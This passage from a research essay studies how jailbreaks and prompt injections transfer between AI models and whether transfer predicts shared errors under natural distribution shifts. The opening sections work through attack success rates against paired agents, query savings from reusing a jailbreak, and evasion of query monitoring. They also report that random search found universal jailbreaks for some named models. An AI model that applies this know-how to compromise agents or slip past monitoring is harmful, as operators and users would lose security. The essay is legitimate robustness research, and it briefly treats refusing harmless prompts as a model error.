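Now suppose an attacker has to compromise two AI agents that read different messages, such as one that handles a company's e-mail and another that approves its payments. The attacker can write a separate injection for each. With the same rates as before, the attacker compromises both agents 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time if the outcomes are independent. Someone who estimated the danger from the 10% exact-attack transfer rate would expect 9%.

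The assumption of independence hardly matters when the method succeeds this often. Each agent resists 10% of the time, so at least one resists at most 20% of the time, and the method works on both between 80% and 90% of the time. Correlation matters much more when success is rare. If the method works on each agent 10% of the time, it works on both 1% of the time under independence, 5.5% of the time if the phi coefficient is 0.5, and 10% of the time if it always succeeds or fails on both together.

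Exact transfer still affects how much work it takes to attack a second model. Suppose a new search takes 100 queries on average, and an attacker already has a prompt that defeats the first model. Trying that prompt on the second model takes one query. If it works one time in ten, trying it first saves about nine queries on average. Exact transfer can matter more if the second developer watches for repeated suspicious queries, since an attack that works on the first try leaves few traces.

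FAR.AI is most concerned about an attacker who needs help from only one model and will try another after a refusal. If a method defeats each of two models half the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 75% of the time when their failures are independent, and 50% of the time when they always fail on the same requests. Differences between models therefore help this attacker, although they protect a system that requires both models to agree. In every domain except biology, random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok and for Gemini, so the robustness of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would not have stopped an attacker who could choose among the four.

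## Does transfer predict shared errors on natural data?

Most failures of deployed models involve no attacker. A model that did well in testing may start to make mistakes when a hospital buys a new scanner or when people photograph objects from unusual angles. Someone who runs two models as a safeguard needs to know whether both will fail on the same inputs. Transfer rates would be more useful if they could help predict this.

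One could test this by measuring, for many pairs of models, how well attacks transfer between them and how often both models err on the same items after a natural distribution shift. One would then check whether pairs with high transfer share more natural errors than expected from their accuracies alone.

The usual score for shared errors is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image networks with people. It is Cohen's kappa, calculated from which answers each of two models gets right and wrong.

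Error consistency, like the phi coefficient, can't reach 1 if the two models' error rates differ. With rates of 20% and 5%, for example, the maximum is 0.35. It also ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so two models count as agreeing when one calls a cat a "dog" and the other calls it a "frog".

### Reasons to expect a link

An adversarial example and an ordinary mistake may come from the same region of the input space. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the connection for random noise. Suppose we add noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image, and a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. The nearest error then lies at a distance of

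d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share μ of the probability below it, which is −2.33 for 1%. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the noise typically has length 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A classifier that mislabels only 1% of the noisy copies must therefore have an error about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

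Neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly followed this formula. The distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example was about the same as for a linear model with the same error rate in noise. Training on noisy images and training on adversarial examples both increased the distance to the nearest error and made the networks more robust to noise.

Ford and colleagues studied one network at a time, but the same geometry applies to a pair of linear models. Each model errs when the noise moves the image far enough along that model's gradient. The correlation between the movements along the two gradients equals the cosine between the gradients, which also determines transfer in the derivation by Demontis and colleagues. Pairs with better-aligned gradients should therefore have more transfer and more shared errors in noise.

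However, the effect on shared errors is very small at realistic cosines. If each model errs on 1% of noisy copies and the cosine is 0.1, both err on about 0.019% of copies, compared with 0.010% if their errors were independent. The phi coefficient is then 0.01, and even a cosine of 0.5 raises it only to 0.12. At a cosine of 0.1, an attack built on one model must be ten times the minimum length that fools that model in order to fool the other. That length is 2.3, less than half the length of the noise. An attacker can therefore fool both models every time, even though their errors on noisy copies are nearly independent.

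That calculation holds for a single image. Across many images, errors will also coincide because some images are harder than others. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) points out that models trained for similar tasks tend to get easy examples right and hard ones wrong, so they aren't independent. Hard images probably also lie closer to most models' decision boundaries, where attacks transfer more easily. But this would raise transfer and shared errors for nearly all pairs of models, so it wouldn't help predict which pairs fail together.

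Some pairs of networks could show more transfer and more shared errors than others because they share more features. If two networks rely on the same faint texture, an attacker can use it against both, and both will err on natural photographs that lack it. *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared the responses of a late layer in pairs of MNIST networks with the same architecture. The responses were very highly correlated in every pair, for both ordinary and adversarial digits, however far apart the networks' weights were. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether pairs with more similar features share more errors.

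The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues also implies a link, since it guarantees more shared perturbations for classifiers that disagree less on ordinary data. But this guarantee is only a minimum, and it applies to images from the original distribution rather than shifted ones.

### Reasons to doubt it

Attacks may change images in ways that never occur in natural data. A new camera angle changes many pixels by a large amount, while a typical attack changes every pixel by a few brightness levels in a pattern that no camera would produce. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that the distances used to compute adversarial examples don't match natural shifts. Two networks could therefore share a weakness to a pattern that appears only in attacked images, and that weakness wouldn't affect their errors on natural data.

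Training against attacks can make a network worse at handling natural shifts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, distinguish core features, which determine the label, from spurious ones, such as the background, which only tend to accompany it. Suppose a core feature and a background feature normally have the same value. A linear model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each. An attack of length ε can shift the first model's output by ε, but the second model's by only 0.71ε, because its weight vector has length √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, which will make mistakes when the background changes.

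The result depends on how the attack is limited. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attack shifts both models' outputs by ε, so relying on the background gives no advantage unless the background feature varies on a larger scale. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five sets of images and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. The effect was stronger for networks trained against attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation.

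This trade-off between robustness to attack and robustness to natural shifts concerns single networks. Across pairs of networks, high transfer could still go with shared natural errors. Awad and colleagues found that attacks transfer especially well between adversarially trained networks. If those networks also rely more on backgrounds, they may fail together on photographs with unusual backgrounds.

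### Robustness of single image networks

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest comparison of attacks with natural shifts, evaluated 204 ImageNet networks individually under 213 conditions. Networks that do better on the standard test nearly always do better on shifted images too, so the paper measured effective robustness, a network's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy its standard score predicts. If ordinary networks that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on a shifted one, a network that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

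They then asked whether networks with high effective robustness to artificial changes also have it for natural ones. The artificial changes were adversarial attacks and corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated fog. These are the correlations:

| Natural shift | With robustness to corruptions | With robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the standard test | 0.24 | −0.05 |
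| ObjectNet, household objects in varied scenes | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to attacks had little or no relation to robustness on newly collected photographs, and only a weak one to robustness on video frames. It was more useful when Taori and colleagues scored each network on the worst of several nearly identical neighbouring frames, a test that resembles an attack. On this test, adversarially trained networks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were usually no more accurate on those frames than the ordinary version, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy.

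These correlations don't show whether two models fail on the same inputs. Two networks that each fail on 30% of ObjectNet would have the same effective robustness whether they failed on the same photographs or on largely different ones. How often a model fails and which inputs it fails on can also have different causes. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked on small language models, more than any other factor, but which jailbreaks worked depended mainly on the individual pretraining run.

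One of the data sets that Taori and colleagues used, ImageNet-A, does show errors on natural photographs transferring from one network to others. It contains only labelled photographs from the internet that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The photographs are unaltered, but selecting them this way works like a transfer experiment with the ResNet-50 as the source. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on the standard test scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on the standard test came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

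The pattern resembles the ranking that could explain the results of the red-teaming competitions. Nearly every weaker network shares the ResNet-50's errors, and stronger networks share fewer of them, so overall accuracy explains much of which networks fail together. A study of pairs has to control for accuracy before it can measure any special similarity between two networks.

### Pairs of image networks

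The transfer index SAT comes closer to answering this question, because Hwang and colleagues compared it with how pairs and groups of networks perform on unaltered photographs. Similar pairs gained less from being combined, which suggests that they share more errors, since a network can't correct mistakes it also makes. The number of photographs that every network in a group got wrong fell when the researchers chose the networks from more of their transfer-based clusters.

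Transfer seems to predict shared errors better than design choices do. Hwang and colleagues found that combining five networks from one transfer-based cluster corrected fewer errors than combining five picked at random. When they clustered the networks by design choices instead, combining five from one cluster reduced errors by 14.37%, slightly more than combining five random ones, so those clusters did not group networks that make the same mistakes.

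However, these comparisons used photographs from ImageNet's validation set, with no distribution shift. An appendix reports a closer relation between the index and identical mistakes, but on images that the researchers had attacked.

Hwang and colleagues also trained all 69 networks further to recognize 102 kinds of flower and kept the 16 that reached at least 95% accuracy. The SAT scores from ImageNet were still closely related to how well pairs of these networks performed together on flowers. Those scores came from different images and a different task, which suggests that they measure something lasting about a pair of networks. But the networks had trained on flower pictures before the test, so this was not a test of how the scores hold up when only the data changes. Networks this accurate also make few mistakes, so there are few shared errors to measure.

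### Shared errors of language models

Language models often give the same wrong answers to exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. In the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices among the wrong options. In the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices.

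Models from the same developer agreed more, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more. On HELM, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 13.5 points more agreement between two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average than between two models of average accuracy. One possible reason is that accurate models mostly miss questions with a very tempting wrong option. Another is that some answer keys are wrong, so two good models both choose the right answer and are marked wrong.

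Two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects them. If one is a version of the other, attacks would probably transfer between them. Comparing errors could then be an easy way to find undisclosed relatives of a model before an attacker does.

The link between transfer and shared errors could be weaker among the most capable models. More accurate models tend to agree more on wrong answers, but capable models often also have stronger safeguards, which leave fewer successful attacks to transfer. Kim and colleagues did not test attacks, and the exam questions were not a natural distribution shift.

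Forecasting provides a different test from exams because real events determine the correct answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

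Some of the events may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence. Excluding those questions barely changed the average correlation, which rose from 0.77 to 0.78.

A bigger problem is that both errors in each correlation contain the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, independently of each other and the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so their errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Real forecasts contain information about the outcome, which changes the baseline, but zero is clearly the wrong baseline. It would be better to correlate the models' forecasts separately among events that happened and events that didn't.

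All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. This is more direct evidence of a common bias, because the shared outcome can't produce it.

### Jailbreaks and ordinary errors in the same models

No study seems to have measured both jailbreak transfer and ordinary errors on the same pairs of models. Angell and colleagues did closely related work, comparing jailbreak transfer with how similarly two models represent harmless instructions. But that similarity doesn't measure shared errors, because two models can represent an instruction similarly whether they answer it well or badly.

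A new pretraining run had a much larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than new safety training did. But Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments on BERT, an older kind of language model, in which a new pretraining run caused less disagreement in ordinary predictions than repeating the final training for the task.

This contrast is a weak reason to doubt that jailbreak vulnerabilities and ordinary errors have the same source, because the BERT models differed from the safety-trained models in both their tasks and their training methods. Measuring both kinds of failure in the same models would remove these differences.

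Chang and colleagues released data that would allow a first test. Their prompts include 1,774 harmless ones, and refusing a harmless prompt is an ordinary error, so one could check whether models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks also refuse the same harmless prompts. However, both failures involve the decision to refuse, so a positive result might not extend to mistakes in arithmetic or history.

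### How to test the link directly

A direct test on images could start from the 69 networks that Hwang and colleagues compared, since their accuracies on ImageNet differ by only a few points. It should use several natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the video frames, and report each separately, because results may differ between them. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) studied 172 pairs of training and test sets and found that the relation between accuracy before and after a shift depends largely on the data set. ImageNet-A would be a poor choice because its makers selected photographs that fooled a ResNet-50, so the test would favour networks unlike that one.

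The transfer score should be the pair term, so that a fragile network doesn't seem similar to every other one. Researchers should build the attacks from photographs that both networks label correctly, and use different photographs to measure natural errors. They should also repeat the measurement with a second attack method, because the choice of attack can greatly change transfer rates.

Researchers could adjust the measure of shared errors for each network's accuracy and each photograph's difficulty, as Jo and colleagues did for exam questions. The difficulty estimates should come from a separate group of networks, because a weakness common to most of the 69 networks would otherwise be mistaken for difficulty. Reporting the unadjusted results too would help anyone who uses one network as a backup for another.

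Even in this narrow group, the models' accuracies will spread out on the shifted images. Before comparing a pair's two scores, the researchers should therefore remove from each score whatever can be predicted from the two models' average accuracy and the difference between their accuracies. They should also check whether transfer predicts shared errors on ObjectNet better than shared errors on the ordinary ImageNet test do. Counting ImageNet errors requires no attacks, so transfer is useful here only if it improves the prediction.

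Noise in the scores limits the correlation the test can find. If repeated transfer measurements correlate at 0.9 with each other, and repeated error measurements at 0.5, even a perfect relation between transfer and shared errors would appear as a correlation of only √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67. Measuring each pair once on each half of the photographs would show how large this effect is.

Ordinary significance tests don't work here because many pairs have a network in common. One unusual network that shares neither attacks nor errors with the others would lower both scores for all 68 of its pairs, which could create a correlation by itself. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 between SAT and the benefit of combining networks. If the pairs were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and −0.32 would be 15 standard deviations from zero. If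 each score depended only on traits of the individual networks, the standard deviation would be about 0.12, and −0.32 would be less than three standard deviations from zero.

The Mantel test, a permutation test, deals with this. The researchers put the transfer scores in one table and the shared-error scores in another, each with a row and a column for every network. They shuffle the networks' names in the transfer table, so that each network's row and column move together, and recompute the correlation between the tables. If 49 of 9,999 shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the original, the p-value is (49 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.005.

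A positive result could still mean only that convolutional networks resemble one another in both tables, and that transformers do too. To test whether transfer predicts shared errors better than architecture type alone does, the researchers can repeat the procedure, shuffling names only among networks of the same type.

The same design would work for language models, with jailbreaks in place of image attacks and exam questions from a new source as the shifted data. A test on the models from Chang and colleagues should include only one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs. Near-copies from the same run would probably share almost all their jailbreaks and most of their ordinary errors, which would produce a positive result without showing whether transfer predicts shared errors between models trained separately.

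Testing commercial models is harder because there are so few. The 13 models in the late 2025 prompt-injection competition form 78 pairs, but if the scores mostly reflect traits of individual models, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. Even a correlation of 0.5 between transfer and shared errors could then easily be due to chance.
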